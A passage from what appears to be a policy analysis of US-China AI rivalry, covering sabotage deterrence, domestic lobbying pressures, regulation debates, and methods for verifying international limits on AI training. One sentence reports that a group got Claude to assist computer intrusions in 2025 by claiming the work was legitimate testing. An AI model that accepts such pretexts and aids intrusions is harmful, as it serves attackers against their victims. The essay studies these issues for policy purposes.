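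Uncertain intelligence makes an attack even harder to justify. If alarms are right 32% of the time, as in the earlier illustration, and an attack has an even chance of stopping the project, the attack prevents domination in 16% of cases. Domination would then have to be more than six times as bad as the expected harm from retaliation to justify attacking. With perfect intelligence, it would only have to be twice as bad. Better spying would prevent attacks on harmless projects but make attacks on dangerous ones more tempting.

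The United States faced a similar choice over China's first atomic bomb. In 1963 Kennedy's envoy tried and failed to interest Khrushchev in limiting China's nuclear programme, and American officials studied ways to destroy its facilities. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than attack without provocation. China tested one the following month. Some American analysts had judged that a nuclear China would not greatly alter the balance of power, which made it easier to wait. A government that expected a rival's AI to disarm it completely would not have that reason to wait.

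Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, especially while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think the risk would rise if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race could also make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

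According to Help Net Security, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages and showed that cheap drones can reach expensive buildings. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it. These events are poor evidence about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because Iran was not trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

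Some policy proposals now openly discuss such attacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow narrowly targeted airstrikes on a forbidden project after diplomacy fails. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, considers how AGI could affect US-China competition. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes argues that the United States should try to sabotage China's systems if China gets ahead, with missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. The reasoning in the MAIM debate applies to whichever state is behind, though most of the debate casts China as the saboteur.

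Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, propose that the leading state reassure its rivals instead. The United States would bind itself not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, for example by writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that govern its models. They admit that such promises are hard to believe. A state that became overwhelmingly powerful could safely break its word, and its leaders or their aims might change. But a rival that is unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, or whether the United States would abuse one, may need only a little reassurance to hold back from war. Hendrycks and Khoja had dismissed this possibility, writing that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances.

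## Pressures at home that keep the competition going

No single person decides how fast the United States or China builds AI. Leaders, agencies, legislators and companies all influence the pace, and some of them gain from the competition whether or not it makes their country safer. Critics of models that treat each state as a single player therefore argue that much of the pressure to race comes from within each country. This challenges plans to deter or reassure a rival, which assume that its government will slow down once racing becomes more dangerous or less necessary.

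The objection that pressures at home also drive competition between states is older than AI. In his farewell address of January 1961, President Eisenhower warned of the influence of a "military-industrial complex", meaning the armed services and the companies that supplied them. The political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision* (1971) that what looks like a government's choice is often the outcome of bargaining between officials who want different things.

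The trust formula can include such pressures. Suppose a leader gains an amount *h* at home by competing, whatever the rival does. This adds *h* to both T and P, and the confidence the leader needs before holding back becomes:

*b* ≥ (P − S + *h*) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With the earlier payoffs (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0), the threshold is (2 + *h*)/3. It is 67% without domestic pressure, 83% when *h* is 0.5 and 100% when *h* is 1. If *h* is above 1, the leader competes even if the rival is certain to hold back. Domestic pressure can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma even though the country's interests have not changed. If voters dislike the race, *h* is negative and the leader needs less trust to hold back.

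### Companies, agencies and leaders

An AI company that delays bears all the resulting losses itself, but it would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster. If it slows down, other companies in its own country can take its customers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company can sincerely believe in both the valuation and the risks and still find it very expensive to stop.

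But companies do not all want the same rules. In August 2026 the largest developers met officials at the White House about oversight of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the unpublished framework.

Agencies often assess the threat that justifies their own budgets. During the missile gap, the Air Force wanted more missiles and gave the highest estimates of the Soviet arsenal. Estimates can be biased upward even if everyone is honest. Suppose three agencies independently estimate a rival's computing power, each with the factor-of-3 uncertainty in the earlier example, and the government acts on the highest figure. That figure will typically be about twice the truth. It is much harder to show that budgets have influenced estimates of China's AI, because the budgets and the estimates are largely secret.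 Some agencies also gain work from caution about AI. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes a June order that required federal agencies to expand their oversight of advanced models.

Leaders can promise victory, and voters can see a new data centre or a record test score, but not an accident that a precaution prevented. Basu writes that President Donald Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. But leaders also face public opposition to AI infrastructure. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) cites a Marist poll in which 65% of registered American voters opposed building data centres in their area.

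### The naval scare of 1909

All three groups were active in Britain before the First World War. From 1906 Herbert Mulliner, the managing director of an arms company that wanted naval orders, warned the Admiralty that the German firm Krupp was expanding its capacity to make heavy guns. By early 1909 the Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its construction of dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time, and asked for six new ones. Winston Churchill and David Lloyd George, who wanted money for social reform, thought four would be enough. The Conservative opposition campaigned for eight with the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait", and the government eventually ordered eight.

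Churchill wrote in *The World Crisis* (1923) that there had been no secret German dreadnoughts. But he thought that he and Lloyd George had been wrong in a deeper sense, because war came in 1914 and Britain needed the ships. Domestic interests had exaggerated a real threat. The German fleet was growing, and German shipbuilders and politicians had their own reasons to support it.

### The claim that regulation helps the rival

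*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the fullest account of how domestic interests use a foreign rival in debates about AI. It criticises a view that Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Supporters of this view argue that governments should win first and regulate later, because the country with the best AI will be the safest, rules slow developers down, and the rival will not wait. On this reasoning, a safety rule at home seems to hand victory to the rival, so anyone who proposes one has to defend its effect on national security as well as the rule itself.

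Abiri shows that this reasoning is common. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It argued that US state laws on AI could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful systems quickly. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but the ban did not become law.

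For the sacrifice to make sense, Abiri argues, a burst of speed has to produce a lasting lead, regulation has to cause a serious delay, and being first has to bring more security than it costs. He disputes all three:

- **The lead does not last.** On the model-comparison site Arena, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power, and it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion.
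- **Regulation need not cause much delay.** A British scheme that lets financial companies test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%. The median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.
- **Being first may not make a country safer.** Others soon copy a dangerous model, and they may remove its safeguards.

If Abiri is right, a state can regulate AI without making itself vulnerable, even if its rival does not regulate. Safety rules would then pose no dilemma, and domestic interests would best explain their absence. His argument does not apply to a long halt in development, which would delay a state's progress however well its government designed it.

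Abiri's evidence is strongest against the claim that all regulation is a serious handicap, but it is much weaker support for the claim that AI regulation would be a minor one. The drug figures compare a slow regulator with a faster one, not with no regulator, and the 9.9 months they report is longer than the estimated American lead of 6.5 months. To show that China regulates AI too, Abiri notes that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. But this example also suggests that rules can cause delays long enough to matter in a close race.

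The convergence on Arena has not continued either. The American lead was about 2.6% in the March 2026 scores, although changes to the site make the figures only roughly comparable. Abiri also writes that the weights of Llama 3 leaked within days, but Meta published them deliberately. The first LLaMA model was the one that leaked, in 2023.

He also does not trace a particular government decision to lobbying. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes how OpenAI's chief lobbyist used DeepSeek's success to argue for lighter regulation. But many of Trump's technology officials came from a group of venture capitalists who already thought the previous administration's policies were too restrictive, so the lobbyist may have been telling them what they already believed.

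### The reply that the rival is real

A company can gain from a warning that is also true. Chinese developers have built models that compete with American ones, and those models would still exist if American lobbyists stopped talking about China. Sakharov's account of the Soviet hydrogen bomb shows that a rival's programme can have its own momentum.

Lost time may also be hard to recover. Suppose two countries double the power of their largest data centres every ten months, and one stops for six months. Its largest site will then have about two thirds of the power it would otherwise have had. After construction resumes, that country will catch up only if it expands its data centres faster than its rival does.

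Abiri has a partial answer, since followers in AI have often grown faster by copying, and a country that fell behind could do the same. But it would need access to the leader's models or methods, and it would have to catch up before the leader used its lead decisively. How much a government should give up to avoid months of delay therefore depends on the size of the first-mover advantage, which remains disputed.

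### What the United States has said and done

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan declared that America was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and made 103 recommendations, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). In the plan's foreword, Trump called unchallenged technological dominance a national security imperative. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) lists three orders issued with the plan, including one to speed up data centre construction and one to promote exports of American AI.

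TIME notes that the plan did not mention AGI or the loss of control over superhuman systems. The plan did acknowledge that frontier systems are poorly understood, and it recommended research on controlling them. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, told the magazine that most people in the administration thought an explosive cycle of AI self-improvement was unlikely. The government was therefore racing for dominance without expecting the self-improvement that makes the race decisive in most of the formal models. Ordinary commercial and military rivalry, along with pressure from industry, explains this better than a belief that the winner takes everything.

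In 2026 the administration became somewhat more cautious. Trump planned to sign in late May an order on reviewing advanced models, but postponed it because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026). The order he signed on 2 June let the government examine a model for up to a month before release, if the developer agreed. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) quotes a consultant who attributed the delay to industry resistance, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI.

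Ninety days is almost half of a 6.5-month lead, so the fear had some basis. But a developer can keep using a model internally and start training the next one while officials examine it. The review would probably have hurt the company's sales much more than it slowed American progress. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the June order and a national security memorandum four days later as a turn towards more custodial policy, after a period in which companies were relatively unrestricted.

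On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces much of its text. Each company promises to:

1. monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking;
2. have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
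3. hire an independent outside evaluator;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* says that the accord also creates no penalties, names no auditors and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that on the same day, while people in the industry were calling for a slower pace, Trump said the United States should not "stifle" AI. At the United Nations the week before, he had rejected pre-emptive regulation.

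The promises seem to be voluntary less because of fear of China than because the companies want to keep control and the president dislikes regulation. If the companies really do carry out these checks, a law requiring them would add little delay. Officials could reply that a law written now would soon be out of date, and the signatories accept that legislation may make sense later. The accord's supporters already disagree about whether it is enough. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

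### What China has said and done

China's leaders also describe AI as a competition, but emphasise self-reliance and practical use. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025, as Abiri recounts, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology, called for mastery of advanced chips and basic software, and warned of unprecedented risks. According to the official summary of the meeting, AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

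The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their intended users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In October 2025, the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for AI to spread through every industry and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Diplomatically, China has presented itself as the more cooperative power. Three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI.

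China's spending is hard to compare with America's, because the private investment figures that Abiri cites leave out much state money and what large companies spend on their own data centres. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. The following month, Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Analysts at Bank of America forecast up to $98 billion of Chinese AI capital spending in 2025, more than half of it from government. That is a large national effort, but TIME puts the data-centre spending of five American companies alone in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

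In China too, provincial officials can advance their careers by delivering what Beijing says it wants, so many provinces promote the same industries. In July 2025 Xi publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Some of China's data centres may therefore exist because officials were competing with other provinces. An American analyst looking at satellite photographs could easily mistake them for part of a national bid to overtake the United States.

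The Chinese government has loosened some rules to help developers, but less than the American argument implies. In 2023 it dropped a proposed licensing requirement for generative AI but kept security assessments and political controls on content. Abiri sees this as a narrower version of the same sacrifice. He acknowledges that the evidence is more circumstantial than for the United States, because Chinese leaders deliberate in private.

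### Whether China is racing for AGI

Some analysts conclude from these policies that China is mainly pursuing wide adoption. Its leaders want factories, hospitals and local governments to use AI, and their targets measure use rather than the power of the best model. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that neither Chinese rhetoric nor investment showed a race to AGI supports this reading, although it dates from May 2025.

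Others point to what Chinese companies say. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, researchers at Georgetown University, argue that besides language models, the state supports other routes to AGI, such as AI that learns by acting in the physical world. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI, so the two camps can read it differently.

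On the public evidence, the Chinese government mainly wants wide adoption of AI, while several leading companies want AGI. This does not settle what the government would do if it came to believe that AGI was close. The chips and engineers needed for adoption would also be useful in a race to superintelligence, so China could change course faster than if it had to start from nothing. But a factory that installs AI a year late still benefits from it, so coming first rather than second matters less in adoption than in such a race. If American officials mistake China's push for adoption for a race to superintelligence, they will overestimate how much Chinese leaders think is at stake in being first.

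### What would happen if one side slowed down

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who modelled arms races between the world wars, assumed that each state arms partly in response to its rival's arms and partly for other reasons. In a simplified version of his model, each state's effort is *d* + *r* × (the rival's effort), where *d* covers the other reasons, including domestic pressure, and *r* is how strongly the state reacts to its rival.

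If *d* is 50 and *r* is 0.5 for both states, each settles at an effort of 100. If lobbying then raises *d* by 10 in state A only, A's effort rises to about 113. The security dilemma also raises B's effort, to about 107, although nothing has changed inside B. B's companies and agencies can then cite A's increase to justify their own.

The explanations lead to different predictions if A cuts its effort from 100 to 60 and B can see the cut. B's effort here is *d*, the part driven by domestic pressures, plus *r* times A's effort. With *d* at 50 and *r* at 0.5, B falls from 100 to 80. If the race is mostly domestic, with *d* at 90 and *r* at 0.1, B falls only from 100 to 96. A rival that saw a chance to win might even speed up, which is the risk in a prisoner's dilemma.

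Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 that the Soviet Union kept building weapons whether the United States built or cut its own. That would suggest a low *r*. But Brown was relying on estimates of Soviet spending, and in 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976. Governments may find it equally hard to tell whether a rival has responded to their restraint in AI.

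Under the structural explanation, Chinese leaders should become less willing to pay for the largest training runs if the United States slowed its frontier developers. Under the domestic explanation, Chinese companies would keep competing with each other and provinces would keep building. Much of China's effort would probably continue in either case, because its adoption policy serves economic aims that do not depend on American models. If China slowed instead, American companies would lose their best argument against regulation but would still compete with each other.

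Domestic pressures explain much of the pace of AI competition and most of why governments have chosen voluntary rules. The structural explanation is still needed, since warnings about China would persuade few people if China had no capable laboratories. Domestic pressures also make the dilemma harder to escape, because even a government that trusted its rival would have to disappoint companies, agencies and supporters who gain from continuing the competition.

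## Why limits on AI are hard to check without exposing secrets

If two governments agreed to limit strategic AI, each would want to verify that the other was keeping the agreement. Inspectors with full access to a rival's laboratories could probably do this, but they could also copy the model weights, learn which training methods work and note where the cooling equipment is easiest to damage. A government may therefore turn inspectors away even if it does not intend to cheat.

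### Two conditions for an agreement

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this problem explains much of the world's spending on weapons. In 2016 governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces, or 2.2% of the world's output. Rivals could often avoid the cost of an arms race by agreeing to the balance of power it would produce, but they seldom do. A state can usually prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect, so fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why such agreements are rare.

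In their model, state A monitors state B, which might secretly arm. B can stay closed, so that A has only its spies and satellites, or it can open up and give A a better chance of detecting a violation. An agreement has to meet a transparency requirement: A must be likely enough to catch cheating that B prefers to comply. It also has to meet a security requirement: A must not learn so much about B's weaknesses that it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the agreement. If *t*₁ is the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and *t*₂ is the highest that B can safely allow, inspections can support an agreement only when:

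*t*₁ ≤ *t*₂

A simplified version shows where the two limits come from. Let B gain G if it cheats undetected and lose L if A catches it. B complies when the chance of detection is at least G/(G + L). Let *t*₀ be the chance that A's spies and satellites would detect cheating without any help from B. Inspections raise that chance, but they also give A information it could exploit, worth E for each full step from 0 to 1. A keeps the agreement as long as this information is worth no more than the agreement itself, V. An agreement is then possible when:

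G/(G + L) ≤ *t*₀ + V/E

If G is 30 and L is 10, A needs a 75% chance of catching a violation. If *t*₀ is 30%, V is 6 and E is 20, B can safely allow a detection chance of at most 60%. No level of inspection satisfies both conditions. At 60%, B would still gain by cheating, and at 75%, A would gain by exploiting what its inspectors had seen, so the two states end up in an arms race that neither wanted.

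Inspections that exposed half as much would raise the upper limit to 90% and make an agreement possible. Satellites that could catch 75% of violations on their own would also make an agreement possible, without any need for inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's full model, if inspections exposed nothing useful, states could reach an agreement however strong the temptation to cheat, because inspectors could look as closely as necessary. With AI, the temptation may be very strong. If a secret lead were worth 190 to B instead of 30, A would need a 95% chance of detecting a violation.

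### The evidence from arms control

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three rivalries. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors tried to find out whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam and his officials discuss this danger in recordings of their meetings. American officials mostly took his refusals as proof that he had something to hide.

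Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, since a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. The British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would reveal how low its stocks had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

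In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could not reliably track. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 agreement allowed much narrower inspections. At one missile factory, for instance, a sensor at the gate would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

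These rivalries account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The cases support the theory well on which weapons states limited and how they checked those limits. They give weaker support to the claim that war in Iraq would have been avoided without the trade-off, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. The effect of the trade-off is also hard to separate from the effect of politics. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s partly because they decided that the army was hiding incompetence rather than vital secrets. Vaynman has since taken up such political causes, arguing in a 2026 book that a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible (New Books Network, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*).

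### Where AI falls

The trade-off between checking limits and protecting secrets is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors need to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors would see.

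| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear technology: close inspection is necessary, but states can tolerate it | Cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft since 1970: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

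Nuclear plants and spacecraft show why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's army. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. But by the late 1970s, satellites had so many military and commercial uses that inspecting them would have revealed far more than whether they were weapons. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biological weapons have a treaty against them, and it has serious verification problems.

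Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. They base this forecast on their theory, since their comparison left out technologies that mainly improve other weapons. But AI models fit the description. A model's weights are a file of numbers whatever their purpose, and the same training and data centres serve military and civilian users. Converting a civilian model may take no work. The group that used Claude for intrusions in 2025 simply told it that the work was legitimate testing. AI is also highly integrated, because one general model can write software, answer customers and sort intercepted messages, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. An inspector who studied such a model closely would learn about all of these uses.

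Grouping AI with cyber weapons is less convincing for the training of frontier models. To check a limit on the size of training runs, observers only need to tell large runs from small ones, not military uses from civilian ones. As long as a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips, they can partly see that difference, which makes such a limit more like one on warships than one on cyber weapons. Inspectors in a large data centre would still come close to trade secrets and customers' data. The difference in size would also matter less over time. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a run an eighth of the size will achieve the same performance after two years.

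The history of missile limits suggests that better cameras alone would not make limits on AI easy to check. Coe and Vaynman attribute the American-Soviet agreement of 1972 to improved satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads. Analysts could easily tell them apart only after the Soviet Union put its missiles in underground silos. The better satellites and the move to silos probably both mattered. Observers can now see data centres better than before, but the buildings look the same from outside whatever the chips are doing.

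For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with them instead of what they have. For example, two governments could agree not to use AI against each other's power grids, and each would notice if the other did. They accept that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. A late response may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would be little use against a rival whose new AI had already made resistance impossible. A proposal in the collection by Kreps and colleagues would create an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian applications, but that distinction is hard to draw.

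### What a verifier has to establish

An agreement might ban training runs above a certain size unless the model passes agreed safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, divides the checking into two tasks. The verifier must establish that a state's declared computing follows the rules, and that the state is doing no undeclared large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly separates finding the chips from checking what they do, and adds the question of whether reported safety tests are authentic.

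*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, is the broadest assessment. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. It concludes that nobody could reliably verify rules on data-centre computing in July 2025, but that five years of serious effort, counted from when governments begin it, could make this possible. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then.

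### Counting from outside

Analysts already use satellite images and other outside evidence to estimate a rival's computing power, and the same evidence could also help to check whether the rival is keeping to an agreement. Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for the remote collection that governments do themselves for this purpose. Such collection makes it difficult for a state to leave its biggest data centres off a declaration, though it cannot show what they are computing. It exposes little, because the state being checked gives no new access.

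A state could evade the count by spreading chips over many ordinary buildings, or by using smuggled chips missing from all records. A cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 10 megawatts if it used as much power per unit of computing as Epoch AI estimated for Huawei's Horinger site. That is a sixteenth of the site's total power. Baker and colleagues would class such a cluster as large-scale, but it would be much harder to spot from the air. Outside counting is in use in 2026 and needs no permission, but its national totals are still very rough.

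### Inspections

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the racks, check the chips against a declaration, trace the cables, and install seals and cameras. This gives them good evidence of what hardware is there and whether anyone has moved it. But they cannot tell by looking at a rack which program it is running, and an operator can change the program in minutes. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because they measure a physical material that takes a long time to produce and that nobody can copy.

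A visit would also reveal how the building's security and cooling work and how the operator connects its chips. Some of this is commercially valuable, and some would help a state planning sabotage. To reduce the exposure, Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI facilities away from secret military equipment. Governments can also limit the visits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Open Skies Treaty let the observed country inspect a surveillance aircraft before the flight and allowed the aircraft to carry only agreed sensors of limited resolution.

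A cheating state would probably use a building it had not declared, or delay the inspectors while it changed what they would see. Inspections need no new technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has decades of experience with them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one as possible models for AI. But inspections require consent, and the United States and China have no agreement that admits inspectors to each other's AI data centres. The outside evaluators in the White House accord of September 2026 would not substitute for such inspectors, because they would work for the American companies that hired them.

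### Records of computing use

Since inspectors cannot see a computation, they could ask for a record of it. A developer would declare each large training run and hand over, under suitable protection, the code, the data and copies of the model saved during training. The inspectors would then repeat short, randomly chosen stretches of the run on their own chips and check that the results match. If the developer had falsified 1% of the stretches, repeating 300 of them would have a 95% chance of exposing it. If it had falsified only 0.1%, the chance would fall to 26%.

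This proves that a declared run happened as described, but not that it was the only one. The verifier therefore also has to compare the total declared computing with what the site could have done, which power meters and other sensors can help estimate. If these instruments measure a site's computing only to within 5%, an operator with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000 of them in the margin of error.

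Baker and colleagues list two problems for research. A developer might design data or code so that a false record passes when an inspector repeats only part of the computation. An honest record can also fail, because the same computation does not always give exactly the same answer on different chips. Developers already save copies of their models during training, which supply some of the evidence needed, but there are no tests that would make this evidence convincing to a hostile government.

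Training records also expose the most secrets. Repeating a training run requires the code and data behind it, and a rival that received these would have most of what it might otherwise try to steal. The method is therefore acceptable only if the verifier can test the records without reading them.

### Hardware that reports limited facts

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published Harack and colleagues' report, describes an ideal scheme as one that shows a state is following the rules while both sides' most important secrets stay secure. The sensor at the missile factory gate did something like this for one fact. For computing, Harack and colleagues propose a procedure built on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Anyone can later check whether a file matches the string, but nobody can work out the contents from the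 string alone. The procedure has three steps:

1. As the developer's chips work, verified hardware produces commitments to the code, data and model weights they use, and the verifier receives only these strings.
2. The developer later brings the real files to a neutral data centre, which both states have built and guard together, and shows that they match the commitments.
3. Both states' tests run on the files inside, and only the results leave the building.

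The verifier would learn, for example, that a run stayed below the limit, but not how the developer trained the model. For this to work, the states would also have to inspect and monitor the hardware at every site involved.

A state that could choose its tests freely might use the answers to reconstruct a rival's secret, even if each answer were only yes or no. Twenty such answers are enough to single out one possibility from about a million. Each side would therefore need to examine the other's tests as well as the answers they produce, but each might also want to keep some of its own tests secret so that developers could not prepare for them.

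The commitments could come from the AI chips themselves. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even from the machine's owner and lets the chip certify what software it is running. But the owner here may be a government with unlimited time alone with the chip. In October 2025 a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted keys that processors use to make such certificates. Designers can respond with better protection, but the attack suggests that confidential computing is not yet strong enough to satisfy a rival state on its own.

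New functions built into chips would take several years to reach most data centres. They would also raise suspicion, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Even location, one of the simplest facts a chip could report, has caused a dispute. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed that exported chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied there were any. In December 2025 it said it had built optional software that could show customers where their chips were.

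The alternative is to put separate devices on the network cables between chips. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months of focused work, since older factories could make them and both states could examine them. They concede that the cost and difficulty of installing the devices widely are unknown. Baker and colleagues are more cautious because the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment around the chips. They expect a determined state to be able to evade both kinds of hardware until researchers solve a long list of problems. For instance, the devices might cover only the declared connections while data passed through an undeclared one.

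Rival states could do some of the research on verification together. Bucknall and colleagues consider it a relatively safe subject for cooperation, and note that American and Soviet scientists worked on nuclear verification methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. The main danger is that one side might plant a hidden weakness in equipment that both would later depend on.

### Interviews and whistle-blowers

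A large secret project needs many people, and some of them may talk. An agreement could let inspectors interview engineers, and could protect and reward employees who report violations through a confidential channel. If each of 100 people involved has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is 63%, compared with 10% if only ten people are involved.

Testimony can reveal things that no sensor would find, such as an undeclared site or an order to falsify records. Much of Iraq's biological weapons programme came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. But an engineer who knows about a violation usually knows valuable technical methods too, so Baker and colleagues recommend narrow, non-public reporting. A state could hide a violation from interviewers by choosing a few loyal staff, coaching them beforehand or threatening their families. Whistle-blowers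 can also be wrong, or have a grudge against their employer.

Baker and colleagues consider these programmes the most ready for use of the cooperative methods, but they don't know how well the programmes would work. The programmes' value may already be declining. If AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, and the ten-person figure will become more realistic. Reporting would also be safer in some countries than in others, so a state whose employees can speak more freely might feel more exposed.

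### Combining the methods

No method needs to be perfect if several can catch the same violation. If outside counting, whistle-blowers and intelligence services each have an independent 40% chance of finding a hidden training site, the chance that at least one finds it is 78%, just above the 75% required in the example at the start of this section. Baker and colleagues propose six such methods, which they consider largely independent: functions on the chips, devices on the network, other sensors, whistle-blowers, interviews and national intelligence.

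But a small site would be harder to photograph, employ fewer potential informants and attract less attention from spies. The three methods would therefore tend to fail together, and the real chance of detection could be much closer to 40% than to 78%. A cheating state would also choose the type of site where it was least likely to be caught. If the verifier could catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 40% at hidden ones, the state would build a hidden site. Expensive chip technology therefore adds little to an agreement until the verifier is confident that it knows where the chips are.

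### Espionage as informal verification

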